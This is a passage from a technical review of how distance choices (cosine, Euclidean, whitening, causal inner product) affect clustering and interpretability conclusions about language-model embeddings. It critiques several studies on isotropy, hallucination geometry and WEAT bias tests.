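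The 80 observations also carry less information than 80 independent ones would, because each corpus appears 16 times. Differences in difficulty between corpora can also obscure an effect within each one. Even with 80 independent observations, a correlation would have to reach about 0.22 to be significant at the 5% level. The study therefore rules out a strong overall relation but not a weak one.

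The whitening in this study is also unusual because the published formula projects the vectors onto the eigenvectors of XᵀX without first subtracting the mean. The code apparently didn't subtract it either. Centring would have brought the average cosine close to zero, but the principal components always had a higher average cosine than the raw vectors. One of the ten directions therefore mostly captured the shared offset.

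More importantly, the study didn't test full whitening. The harm from whitening grows with the number of dimensions, as the previous section showed. AG-news has four topics of nearly equal size, so after standard whitening the squared distance between two topic centres is at most 8. The average squared distance between two documents on the same topic is at least 14 in 10 dimensions and at least 1,530 in BERT's full 768. The good results for whitening therefore apply to truncated whitening of documents with a few broad topics, and aren't evidence for whitening all 768 dimensions before searching for hundreds of token clusters.

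### The argument that isotropy excludes clusters

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that a set of points cannot be isotropic and also contain well-defined clusters. They measure clusters by the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and let b be its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

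$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

which approaches 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. They replace this score with a simpler objective,

$$O_S=\sum_{x,y}s(x,y)\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

where s is 1 for points with different labels and −1 for points with the same label. Maximising it means pushing different clusters apart and pulling each cluster together.

They measure isotropy by IsoScore. With v as the list of variances along the principal directions, maximising IsoScore is the same as maximising the cosine between v and a list of ones:

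$$\cos(\mathbf 1,v)=\frac{\sum_i v_i}{\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

They then keep only the numerator, which is proportional to the sum of squared distances over all pairs, including pairs within a cluster. So isotropy seems to require large distances within clusters, while the silhouette requires small ones. They conclude that both can reach their maximum only if no two points share a label.

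The mistake is dropping the denominator. The numerator alone is the total variance, which measures the cloud's size, not its shape. Stretching a round cloud along one direction increases the total variance but lowers IsoScore. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they ignore the denominator, but they keep the conclusion that depends on ignoring it.

The step from distances to squared distances also fails. Its stated justification is that the square root is an increasing function, but increasing functions don't always preserve the order of sums. For example, distances of 1 and 3 have a smaller sum than two distances of 2.1 (4 versus 4.2), but a larger sum of squares (10 versus 8.82).

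### Four clusters that are isotropic

Four equally large clusters in the plane refute the general claim. Their centres are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and each has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. The centres contribute a variance of 0.5 along each axis and the spread within clusters adds 0.01, so the total variance is 0.51 along both axes. The two coordinates are also uncorrelated, so IsoScore is 1, its maximum. The average cosine is 0.

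The clusters are also clearly separated. Neighbouring centres are 1.41 apart, 14 times the standard deviation, and the average silhouette is about 0.87. If each cluster shrinks to a single point, the silhouette rises to 1 and IsoScore stays at 1, the maximum for both, although many points share a label.

The example works because there are more clusters than dimensions. With K clusters, the deviations of the centres from the overall mean, weighted by cluster size, add up to zero. The centres can therefore spread over at most K − 1 directions. If the clusters are so tight that they have almost no variance of their own, all the variance lies in those directions. When K is at most d, at least one direction has almost no variance, so the data can't be isotropic. The participation ratio is then at most about K − 1, which gives

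$$\mathrm{IsoScore}\le\frac{K-2}{d-1}$$

With d + 1 clusters or more, this limit disappears. A triangle of three clusters is already enough in the plane.

The limit also weakens when the clusters have some width. Suppose a share β of the total variance lies between the clusters, the clusters are equally large and round, and their centres are all the same distance apart. Then

$$\frac1{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\beta^2}{K-1}+\frac{1-\beta^2}{d}$$

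The table applies this to 14 topics, the same number as in DBPedia, in BERT's 768 dimensions. Its last column gives the distance between two cluster centres, measured in standard deviations within a cluster.

| Variance between topics | Participation ratio | IsoScore | Silhouette | Distance between centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 0.016 | 1 | No limit |
| 50% | 49 | 0.063 | 0.31 | 41 |
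| 10% | 486 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 14 |

In the last row, the centres are 14 standard deviations apart, so assigning each document to the nearest true centre would almost never go wrong. The silhouette is still close to 0, because small differences in hundreds of irrelevant directions add up to large distances between documents on the same topic. In high dimensions, a few clusters in isotropic data tend to have a low silhouette, though they can still be perfectly distinguishable. A low silhouette is therefore poor evidence that a partition of activations reflects no real structure.

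Even perfectly tight clusters could be fairly isotropic in the setting where Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT, with 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions. If the cluster centres were random draws from a round cloud, the participation ratio would be about 434 and IsoScore about 0.57. Rudman and colleagues measured an IsoScore below 0.18 for BERT, so having many concept clusters can't by itself explain the model's anisotropy. Broad categories of related concepts could explain part of it, since they would concentrate the centres in fewer directions, and rogue dimensions could explain another part.

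### What the optimisation experiments add

Mickus and colleagues also tested their claim on real vectors. They trained a linear classifier and the vectors together, but kept the model that had produced the vectors fixed. After each of 1,000 updates, they computed IsoScore and the silhouette of the true labels.

| Labels | Vectors | Items | Pearson correlation of silhouette and IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
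| Positive or negative review | Sentences | 10,662 | −0.81 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | Sentences | 9,842 | −0.88 |
| Part of speech | Words | 11,462 | −0.95 |
| Broad meaning category | Words | 2,275 | −0.98 |

The silhouette rose and IsoScore fell in all four cases. Mickus and colleagues found the same pattern with three sentence encoders on eight further classification tasks, where every correlation was −0.838 or stronger.

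These results fit the narrower claim and the general one equally well. With two labels, the classifier's loss depends only on a vector's position along a single direction, so training mostly stretches the data along that direction. Every experiment used far fewer labels than dimensions, which is when tight clusters force unequal variance. The size of the correlations adds little evidence, because any two scores that move steadily in opposite directions during training will have a strong negative correlation. An experiment with more labels than dimensions could have distinguished between the two claims.

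Ait-Saada and Nadif found no significant correlation between anisotropy and clustering quality. One transformation that increased anisotropy improved the clusters, but so did whitening, which made the vectors much more isotropic. Mickus and colleagues present their argument as a mathematical explanation of earlier findings, including these, but they overstate the study's result when they describe it as showing that high anisotropy yields high-quality representations for clustering. The whitening result is also hard to reconcile with a general incompatibility between isotropy and clustering.

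More usefully, they suggest that tasks differ because sentence similarity and search require graded rankings, while classification only requires that the groups be distinguishable. Clusters would put sudden jumps into the similarities used for ranking. This could explain why whitening can improve scores on similarity benchmarks without preparing the data well for clustering.

### Whitening on current embedding models

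Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, compared corrections on five models trained to produce text vectors. They estimated the mean and principal components from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, then tested the corrections on MMTEB, a large multilingual collection of benchmark tasks. The table gives the change in each model's average score, in percentage points, over 333 to 462 tasks. The vectors have length 1, so the expected cosine between two of them is the square of the mean vector's reported length.

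| Model | Expected cosine | Mean direction removed | Centred, top component removed | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.72 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.58 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.35 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.35 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

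Full whitening lowered the average for every model. Removing one direction helped slightly when the offset was large. Sampling noise is unlikely to have caused the drop from whitening, since even the 1,024-dimensional model had about 98 sentences per dimension. A mismatch between Wikipedia and the benchmark texts may have contributed. Ren and colleagues tested only one form of whitening and don't claim that every form would fail.

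Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after centring also mattered. The model with the largest offset gained 0.07 points from centring alone and 0.59 from centring followed by rescaling. Rescaling doesn't change cosines, so the difference must come from tasks whose methods use vector length, such as k-means.

These averages combine clustering with several other kinds of task. The paper's results for individual clustering tasks cover only the removal of the mean direction, and they are mixed. On BigPatentClustering, 21% of 38 models had an unusually large gain and 3% an unusually large loss, relative to each model's own average change. On SpanishNewsClustering, the figures were 16% and 29%. So the experiment is a good reason not to whiten by default, but it doesn't show how much whitening harms clusters.

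### Prompts, dimensions and distance

Some current models accept a prompt along with the text, such as an instruction to identify a post's topic. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, gave five such models the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different prompts. In every model, prompts for clustering produced less isotropic vectors than prompts for search or sentence similarity. For gte-Qwen2, whose vectors have 3,584 dimensions, IsoScore was 0.0058 with clustering prompts and 0.0784 with similarity prompts. These values correspond to participation ratios of about 22 and 282.

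One would expect this if the clustering prompt concentrates the model's variance on differences between topics. The result doesn't show that the lower isotropy improves the clusters, because Tsukagoshi and Sasano didn't compare clusterings of the same labelled texts under both kinds of prompt.

They did test how gte-Qwen2's clusters change when the vectors have fewer dimensions. The scores are V-measures (equal to NMI as defined earlier) multiplied by 100 and averaged over three labelled collections: Reddit posts, Stack Exchange posts and arXiv papers.

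| Dimensions kept | First coordinates | Principal components | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 |
| 8 | 56.1 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| 16 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| 64 | 67.4 | 68.5 | 65.6 |
| 1,024 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 65.3 |
| All 3,584 | 68.4 | – | – |

UMAP did best at up to 8 dimensions, but it never matched the full vectors. At 10 dimensions, the number used in the 2023 study, it would have lowered gte-Qwen2's score by about three points, whereas it had improved the scores of BERT and RoBERTa. It probably helped those two models by correcting flaws in vectors that weren't trained for comparing texts. Token activations in a language model are more like those vectors, so the BERT result may be the better guide to them. Principal components are the safer choice on gte-Qwen2, since 64 of them clustered as well as all 3,584 coordinates.

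*Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora* (2025) visually compared cosine and Euclidean distance on vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It clustered the vectors with DBSCAN, which groups points that have enough neighbours within a chosen radius, and repeated this with different radii to produce a tree of clusters. Cosine distance on all 4,096 dimensions gave poorly separated branches, while Euclidean distance on 10 or 2 principal components gave much more detailed trees.

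The paper's comparison changes the distance and the number of dimensions at the same time. If the original vectors had length 1, switching to Euclidean distance alone would have changed nothing, so the improvement would have to come from the principal components.

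## Interpretability conclusions that depend on the distance

Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from clusters of activations: whether the activations form groups at all, which tokens share a group, and how the groups relate, such as whether one group lies nearer to a second than to a third. Conclusions about how groups relate depend most on the choice of distance, because they can reverse even when every group keeps the same members.

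Suppose three tight, equally large clusters have their centres at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The Euclidean distance from the first cluster is 3 to the second and 4 to the third. Halving the second coordinate reduces the 4 to 2, so the third cluster becomes the first's nearest neighbour, although no token has changed cluster. If the researcher had requested two clusters instead of three, this rescaling would change which pair the algorithm merges. Membership in a coarse partition therefore depends on the distances between finer clusters.

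The choice of distance matters mainly for claims that activations don't distinguish known groups, since groups that don't separate under one distance may separate under another. Clear separation under one distance is enough to show that the activations do distinguish them.

### Whether a word's occurrences stay together

Ethayarajh asked whether a model picks one of a few fixed vectors for each word or produces a different one in every context. His main measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine between a word's activations in different contexts. Because even unrelated words have high cosines in an anisotropic layer, he subtracted the average cosine between random words. The adjusted value fell with depth in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, and he called GPT-2's last layer almost maximally context-specific. Words like "the" and "of" had some of the lowest values despite having few meanings, so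 he concluded that the models don't choose from a finite list of word senses.

Subtracting the average doesn't fully correct for anisotropy. Suppose all activations have about the same length, and their average squared length is the sum of a shared offset M, differences between words B, and differences between contexts W. Then

$$\text{random words}=\frac{M}{M+B+W},\qquad \text{same word}=\frac{M+B}{M+B+W},\qquad \text{adjusted}=\frac{B}{M+B+W}$$

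With M = 98 and B = W = 1, the average cosine is 0.98 between random words and 0.99 between uses of the same word, so the adjusted self-similarity is only 0.01. Without the offset, the same activations give cosines of 0 and 0.5, so the adjusted value is 0.5. An adjusted value near zero can therefore come from a large offset alone. Dividing the adjusted value by 1 minus the random-word average gives 0.5 in both cases, the share of the variation that lies between words.

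When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine, self-similarity was high in every layer. The finding that late layers hardly keep a word's occurrences together therefore doesn't hold without those coordinates, but the more basic finding that context changes a word's activation still does.

Ethayarajh also compared each word's vector with the average vector of its sentence. By this measure, words in the same sentence became more alike with depth in ELMo and less alike in BERT, while in GPT-2 they were no more alike than random words. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates, this similarity rose steadily with depth and looked much the same across their models. The contrast between BERT and GPT-2 seems to have come from a few coordinates.

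This sentence measure has a separate flaw, because the average includes the word being compared with it. If n unrelated words of equal length have an average cosine of c with one another, each has a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{n}}$$

with their mean. For ten words and c = 0.4, that is 0.68, so subtracting the random-word average leaves 0.28 even though the words have nothing to do with one another. BERT's positive adjusted values are therefore weak evidence that words in the same sentence are alike. The flaw probably doesn't explain the steady rise in the repeated test, because the average cosine there never exceeded 0.25, and the excess for ten unrelated words is close to 0.32 throughout that range.

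Ethayarajh's best-known result is that a single fixed vector explains, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's activations. This figure comes from a third measure, which again subtracts the value for random words. In GPT-2's last layer, that value must be close to 1, so the adjusted figure would have been below 5% however much a word's activations varied with context. The figure is more informative in layers with a smaller offset, but Timkey and van Schijndel replicated only the other two measures.

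### Whether kinds of hallucination separate after whitening

Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, distinguishes three types of hallucination, meaning output that is false or doesn't fit the context. In drift, the context is too weak to guide the model. In a wrong-cluster error, the model commits to the wrong meaning of an ambiguous phrase. In a coverage gap, the prompt asks about something outside the training data. In earlier work on GPT-2-small, he found that coverage gaps differed from the other two types in the length of the activations, but he could not tell drift from wrong-cluster errors.

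He wrote 30 prompts for each type, such as "For example" for drift, "The seal was broken on the" for wrong-cluster errors and an invented scientific term for coverage gaps. GPT-2-small continued each prompt by up to 60 tokens, and he stored the last-layer activation of every generated token. He whitened these activations along 256 principal directions, using about 2,400 activations from other prompts to estimate the covariance. He then divided that reference sample into 40 clusters with k-means and measured each generated token's highest cosine similarity to any cluster centre. He repeated the text generation with 20 random seeds.

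| Comparison | Median effect size | Significant runs out of 20 | Significant after correction for multiple tests | Runs with the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cluster and gap | 0.31 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong cluster and drift | 0.21 | 7 | 3 | 17 |
| Drift and gap | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

An effect size of 0.31 means that a random wrong-cluster prompt scores higher than a random gap prompt about 65% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Drift and wrong-cluster errors were indistinguishable before whitening, and after it the corrected test still failed to separate them in 17 of 20 runs. Whitening helped separate wrong-cluster errors from gaps, but the length of the raw activations had already separated them in four runs.

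Korun interprets the highest cosine as commitment to a cluster. It averages 0.180 for wrong-cluster prompts and 0.168 for gaps, or 79.6 and 80.3 degrees from the nearest centre. In 256 dimensions, a random direction would have a highest cosine of about 0.135 with 40 randomly placed centres, so none of the types lies close to a cluster. Whitening contributes to this, because by the limit derived earlier, the squared distance between the centres of two of 40 equally large clusters can't exceed 80 after whitening, while the average squared distance between two points in the same cluster is at least 434.

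The 20 seeds also give less support than they seem to, because every run uses the same prompts. With 15 prompts per type, a different measure, the entropy of a token's similarities to the 40 centres, separated drift from gaps in 13 of the 20 runs after correction, and the difference had the same direction in all 20. With 30 prompts per type, it separated them in only one run. Korun reports this false positive but still defends the main result partly by its consistent direction across seeds, which the false positive also had.

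His strongest result comes from the 256 directions with the least variance, which the main analysis discards. There, wrong-cluster errors and gaps differed after correction in 16 of 20 runs, with an effect size of 0.58. But this result has the same problem, because he ran the test with only the original 15 prompts per type. He thinks drift and wrong-cluster errors didn't separate because GPT-2-small has only 124 million parameters, but he hasn't yet tested a larger model. The study also labels prompts rather than outputs, so differences in the prompts' subject or style could produce the same effects.

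### Whether answer clusters appear at one layer

In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the activation of the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the letter of its answer. At one transition between layers, IsoScore dropped sharply and the activations split into clusters by correct answer. The table gives the values just before and after that transition for ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, with four worked examples in each prompt.

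| Model | Silhouette | ARI with correct answers | Decoding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.02 to 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.88 | 0.33 to 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 to 0.11 | 0.25 to 0.62 | 0.47 to 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.01 to 0.07 | 0.08 to 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.31 to 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.78 |

The rise in the silhouette could reflect a change in variance instead of a new grouping. For K equally large, round clusters at equal distances in many dimensions, with a share β of the total variance between them, the Euclidean silhouette is approximately

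$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}}}$$

With four answers, Qwen3-8B's rise from 0.02 to 0.27 corresponds to an increase in β from about 3% to 40%. The layer could have produced this increase by stretching the few directions that already distinguished the answers by a factor of about 4.6. Such a stretch would make the clusters detectable with Euclidean distance without adding any information about the answer. This explanation fits the rise in the share of variance held by Qwen3-8B's top ten principal components, from 38% before the transition to 63% after it.

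ARI doesn't rule this out, because the clusters come from k-means, which also favours high-variance directions. Decoding accuracy is better evidence because it comes from reading an answer from each activation, without using distances between them. But a fixed decoder can miss information that lies in directions it doesn't read, or that other variation obscures. Before the transition, accuracy was 0.58 in Mistral and 0.47 in Llama-3.1-8B, well above the 0.25 expected from guessing, while the silhouettes were 0.04 and 0.00. In these two models, at least, the activations contained information about the answer before the silhouette showed it. A linear classifier trained on the earlier layer would be a fairer test, because stretching a direction doesn't change which groups such a classifier can separate.

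The clusters after the transition are real, but they match the model's predicted answers more closely than the correct ones. When Qwen3-8B answered questions from OpenBookQA, another question set, without worked examples, its clusters had an ARI of 0.94 with the letters it went on to predict and 0.65 with the correct letters. Llama-3.2-3B's clusters were much weaker, with ARIs of 0.20 and 0.08.

Coskun and colleagues treat the drop in isotropy as a separate sign that the representations reorganise. The previous section showed that IsoScore falls as a few clusters become more distinct, so the drop is not fully separate from the clustering. Coskun and colleagues also conclude that the drop occurs regardless of the task, but in their own results for MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, isotropy did not fall at the transition in 57 of the 60 combinations of model, prompt format and number of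 examples.

They then removed the top ten principal components just after the transition. Final accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 69% to 35% in Mistral and from 79% to 41% in Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 86% to 82% in Qwen3-8B, where the clusters re-formed a few layers later. Removing ten components from earlier layers reduced accuracy much less. This shows that the models use those components after the transition, but not that they need anisotropy. The removed directions probably contained the differences between the answers, which is consistent with the ARI near zero after the removal.

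The evidence supports answer clusters in the later layer, but it doesn't show that the earlier layer lacks them. The study doesn't report results with cosine or whitened distance, which might have revealed the clusters in an earlier layer.

### Whether one group lies nearer to another

Researchers use the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to look for social biases and other associations in word vectors. It compares two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, with two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word w gets a score s(w), its average cosine with the first attribute set minus its average cosine with the second. The effect size is

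$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

where X and Y are the target sets. Since people choose the members of every set in advance, a change of distance can affect only the relations between the sets.

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran ten such tests on seven models, first with cosine on the raw vectors and then after ZCA whitening. They estimated the mean and covariance from up to 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. In the table, SimCSE refers to versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained, without labels, to compare sentences.

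| Model | Average cosine before whitening | Significant results lost | Significant results gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.06 | 3 | 0 |
| GloVe | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.39 | 1 | 3 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.48 | 2 | 1 |
| BERT | 0.82 | 3 | 2 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 2 | 3 |

Whitening changed the significance of 22 of the 70 results. In GPT-2, it reversed an association. With raw cosine, weapons were closer to pleasant words than musical instruments were, with an effect size of −0.87. After whitening, the effect size was 1.05 in the expected direction. Ono and colleagues count this as a result that became significant, because they test for effects in only one direction. But only 0.07% of random regroupings of the target words gave an effect size as low as the raw one, so the two distances support opposite conclusions.

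Male names were significantly closer to career words, and female names to family words, in six of the seven models both before and after whitening. The same was true of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. The associations between racial groups' names and pleasant or unpleasant words were less stable, and accounted for eight of the 12 results that lost significance. In BERT, all three race tests lost significance, with one effect size falling from 1.19 to 0.31. These eight results are not independent, however, because two of the three race tests gave almost identical effect sizes in several models.

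Ono and colleagues use the average cosine to measure the severity of anisotropy, but across the seven models its rank correlation with the number of changed results is only about 0.39. The formula for d suggests why. Adding the same amount to every cosine cancels when the score subtracts one average from the other, and multiplying them all by the same amount cancels when d divides by the standard deviation. A pure offset with vectors of similar length should therefore hardly affect the test. The changes more likely come from unequal variance, which the average cosine doesn't measure.

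It's also unclear whether to believe the result before or after whitening. For GPT-2, whitening raised the correlation with human ratings of word similarity on SimLex-999 from 0.10 to 0.41, so the whitened result deserves more trust. For Word2Vec, whitening reduced the association of mathematics with male words and the arts with female words from 0.97 to 0.09. The ratings give little reason to prefer either value, because the correlation rose by only 0.03 on SimLex-999 and fell by 0.03 on WordSim-353, another set of ratings. Whitening may have removed an irrelevant difference or shrunk a real one that had a large variance.

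Counting significant results exaggerates some changes and can hide large ones. SimCSE-BERT was counted as gaining an association between types of disease and permanence when its effect size rose from 0.96 to 1.38, but the original p-value was 0.052, just above the threshold. GPT-2's effect size on one race test fell from 1.24 to 0.57 but remained significant.

### Which tokens share a concept

The named concepts of Dalvi and colleagues are claims about which activations belong together, as are the clusters that Yu and colleagues use to explain individual predictions. The annotators' approval doesn't show how many of the concepts would reappear with cosine or whitened distance. Comparing Ward's method with k-means wouldn't show this either, since both use squared Euclidean distance.

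Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R on tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. They clustered up to 20 randomly chosen occurrences of each word in the training text. To explain a new prediction, they identified the words that influenced it most and used logistic regression to assign each word's activation to a cluster. The other members of those clusters served as the explanation.

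The classifier's training labels are the cluster numbers, so high accuracy on held-out tokens would show that it can reproduce the partition. It could also reproduce a partition based on another distance, so its accuracy doesn't test the choice of distance.

The explanations can depend on the distance in ways that are hard to see. For the same input and the same correct prediction, XLM-R's explanation was a large cluster with many words about finance and economics, whereas RoBERTa's was a small cluster mostly of units of measurement. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the models learned and structured the task. They may be right, but a high-variance coordinate in only one of the models could also produce clusters of different breadth. Standardising both sets of activations and clustering them again would help to tell these two causes apart.

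Their finding that the last layer's concepts match predictions best could also depend on the choice of distance. In the sentiment task, the most influential token in that layer is a special token that represents the whole review. If one high-variance coordinate nearly determines the fine-tuned model's answer, as in Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff's tests, Euclidean clusters would split by predicted sentiment, but clusters found after whitening might split by the film's subject.

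There is some evidence that the concepts affect the models' predictions. When Yu and colleagues altered activations using the most influential concept, the prediction changed in up to 46% of cases. This makes it unlikely that the clusters are arbitrary, but concepts found with another distance might change predictions just as often if used in the same way.

The choice of distance matters most for the cluster that Dalvi and colleagues traced to gender associations. The cluster combines family members such as "Granny" with domestic workers such as "Maid". These groups could easily form separate clusters, so whether they merge depends on how close they are under the chosen distance. A different distance might separate them, and the association would then be missing from the partition even if BERT had learned it.

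## Choosing a distance and testing the partition

The way a model computes gives researchers reason to prefer some distances over others, but it doesn't determine which one to use. They therefore have to choose a distance that suits their question and then check which clusters still appear when they use a different one.

### What the model's layers read

Models such as Llama and Qwen rescale each activation before a block reads it, which favours cosine over raw Euclidean distance.

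Length still matters after the block computes its output, because that output is added to the original activation, not the rescaled one. Suppose the activation is (3, 0) and the block adds (0, 3). The sum points 45 degrees away from the original direction. A longer activation, (6, 0), is rescaled to the same input, so the block adds the same (0, 3), but the sum, (6, 3), points only about 27 degrees away. Long activations therefore change direction more slowly from layer to layer. Discarding length is safest when studying what the next block receives.

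Where in the model the researcher reads the vectors also matters. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that an attention head uses its queries and keys only through their dot products. Stretching all of a head's queries along one direction and shrinking its keys along it by the same factor would change the cosines between keys without changing the model's behavior. Clusters of keys therefore depend partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to produce.

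The activations that pass from layer to layer have less of this freedom. If they were stretched along one coordinate, the next rescaling would divide each token by a different amount, and later weights couldn't exactly undo that. Later weights could undo a rotation, but a rotation can change only the standardised partition among the common ones. Yao and colleagues would treat such a partition as a fact about one trained set of weights, and would want to see it in several training runs before generalising. Most researchers can't retrain a large model to check this, but they can limit their claims to the model they have.

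### Transformations that leave the output unchanged

There is more freedom at the end of the model. A language model scores each word y in its vocabulary by the dot product of the final activation λ with that word's output vector γ(y), also called its unembedding vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. For any invertible matrix A,

$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top\,(A\,\gamma(y))=\lambda^\top\gamma(y)$$

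so if the activations and the output vectors change in compensating ways, every score stays the same.

Rescaling activations can completely change the clusters without changing the model's predictions. Suppose four final activations lie at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Splitting them into two clusters by either Euclidean or cosine distance groups them by the sign of the first coordinate. Now multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 4 and divide the second coordinate of every output vector by 4. These changes cancel, so the model predicts the same words with the same probabilities. But the activations are now at (2, 4), (2, −4), (−2, 4) and (−2, −4), and either distance gives clusters that differ in the sign of the second coordinate.

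Llama's design allows this kind of change because its final rescaling multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If we multiply one of these weights by 4 and divide the matching coordinate of every output vector by 4, the model's predictions stay the same.

The freedom doesn't extend to the offset of the activations. Adding the same vector to all the output vectors changes every word's score by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but adding a vector to all the activations changes some words' scores more than others. Centring the activations is therefore the researcher's choice and can't be justified by the model's output.

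The clearest analysis of such rescalings concerns matrix factorisation, the method behind the recommender systems mentioned earlier. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) compared two ways of penalising large values during training. One penalises only the product of the two learned matrices, so it allows rescalings that change the cosines. In one special case, an allowed rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0.

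The second penalises each matrix separately, much as weight decay does in neural networks. It determines the vectors up to a rotation, so their cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues note that unique cosines may still not be the best measure of meaning.

They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three permitted rescalings of the same trained model gave very different patterns of cosines between items. They compared the patterns visually, so the comparison doesn't show how many items a clustering algorithm would have misplaced.

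Language models are usually trained with some weight decay, which makes them more like the second case. Training therefore does favor particular cosines, but partly for reasons unrelated to meaning. Bouhsine proves that the ambiguity disappears if training holds the vectors to length 1.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in trained networks. He inserted an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and its inverse before the classifier, which left every prediction the same. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the cosine between two inputs changed by 0.13 on average. The overlap between an input's ten nearest neighbours before and after, measured as the number shared divided by the number in either set, was 0.72. Two sets of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 members, so about 16% of the neighbours changed,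 not 28% as Cain concludes. An image network gave almost the same overlap. The size of the effect depends on the inserted matrix, so these figures don't predict how much a language model's clusters would change.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to choose among the equivalent geometries. They treat a concept as something that can vary on its own, such as gender, and represent it by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

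A causal inner product replaces the ordinary dot product with one that makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular. To estimate it, Park and colleagues assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any separable concept. They also need enough separable concepts to span the whole space. These assumptions narrow the choice to a family of inner products with d free numbers, where d is the number of coordinates. They have no principle for choosing within the family, so they take the simplest member:

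$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma'$$

The covariance is that of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. For output vectors, the formula amounts to whitening. It is easy to assume that it does the same for activations, but it does the reverse. The inner product corresponds to A = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) in the compensating transformation, and activations transform by the inverse transpose of A, which is Cov(γ)^(1/2). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same pair of maps. The squared distance between two activations is therefore

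$$(\lambda-\lambda')^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,(\lambda-\lambda')$$

with the covariance uninverted. The squared Mahalanobis distance differs in two ways, since it uses the covariance of the activations themselves and inverts it. Suppose both the activations and the output vectors have variances of 9 and 1 along two uncorrelated coordinates. A difference of 1 along the first coordinate adds 9 to the squared causal distance but only 1/9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

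Replacing λ with λ′ changes each word's score, and the formula gives the variance of that change over the vocabulary. Two activations are close if they give every word nearly the same score, apart from a constant added to all the scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. Because this distance depends only on the scores, it stays the same under every compensating transformation. It should also change little with a rogue dimension that hardly affects predictions, such as those that Timkey and van Schijndel found in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

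### How well the assumptions hold

Park and colleagues tested the idea on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, gender and pairs of languages. Under the causal inner product, most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular. The ordinary dot product also worked to some extent in that model, which surprised them, but the causal inner product was clearly better. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed to capture meaning, while the causal one still worked. They also converted the gender direction into an activation direction and added multiples of it to the final activation of "Long live the". When the multiple was large enough, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. This is good evidence for the conversion between the two spaces, but it doesn't test whether the distance groups activations well.

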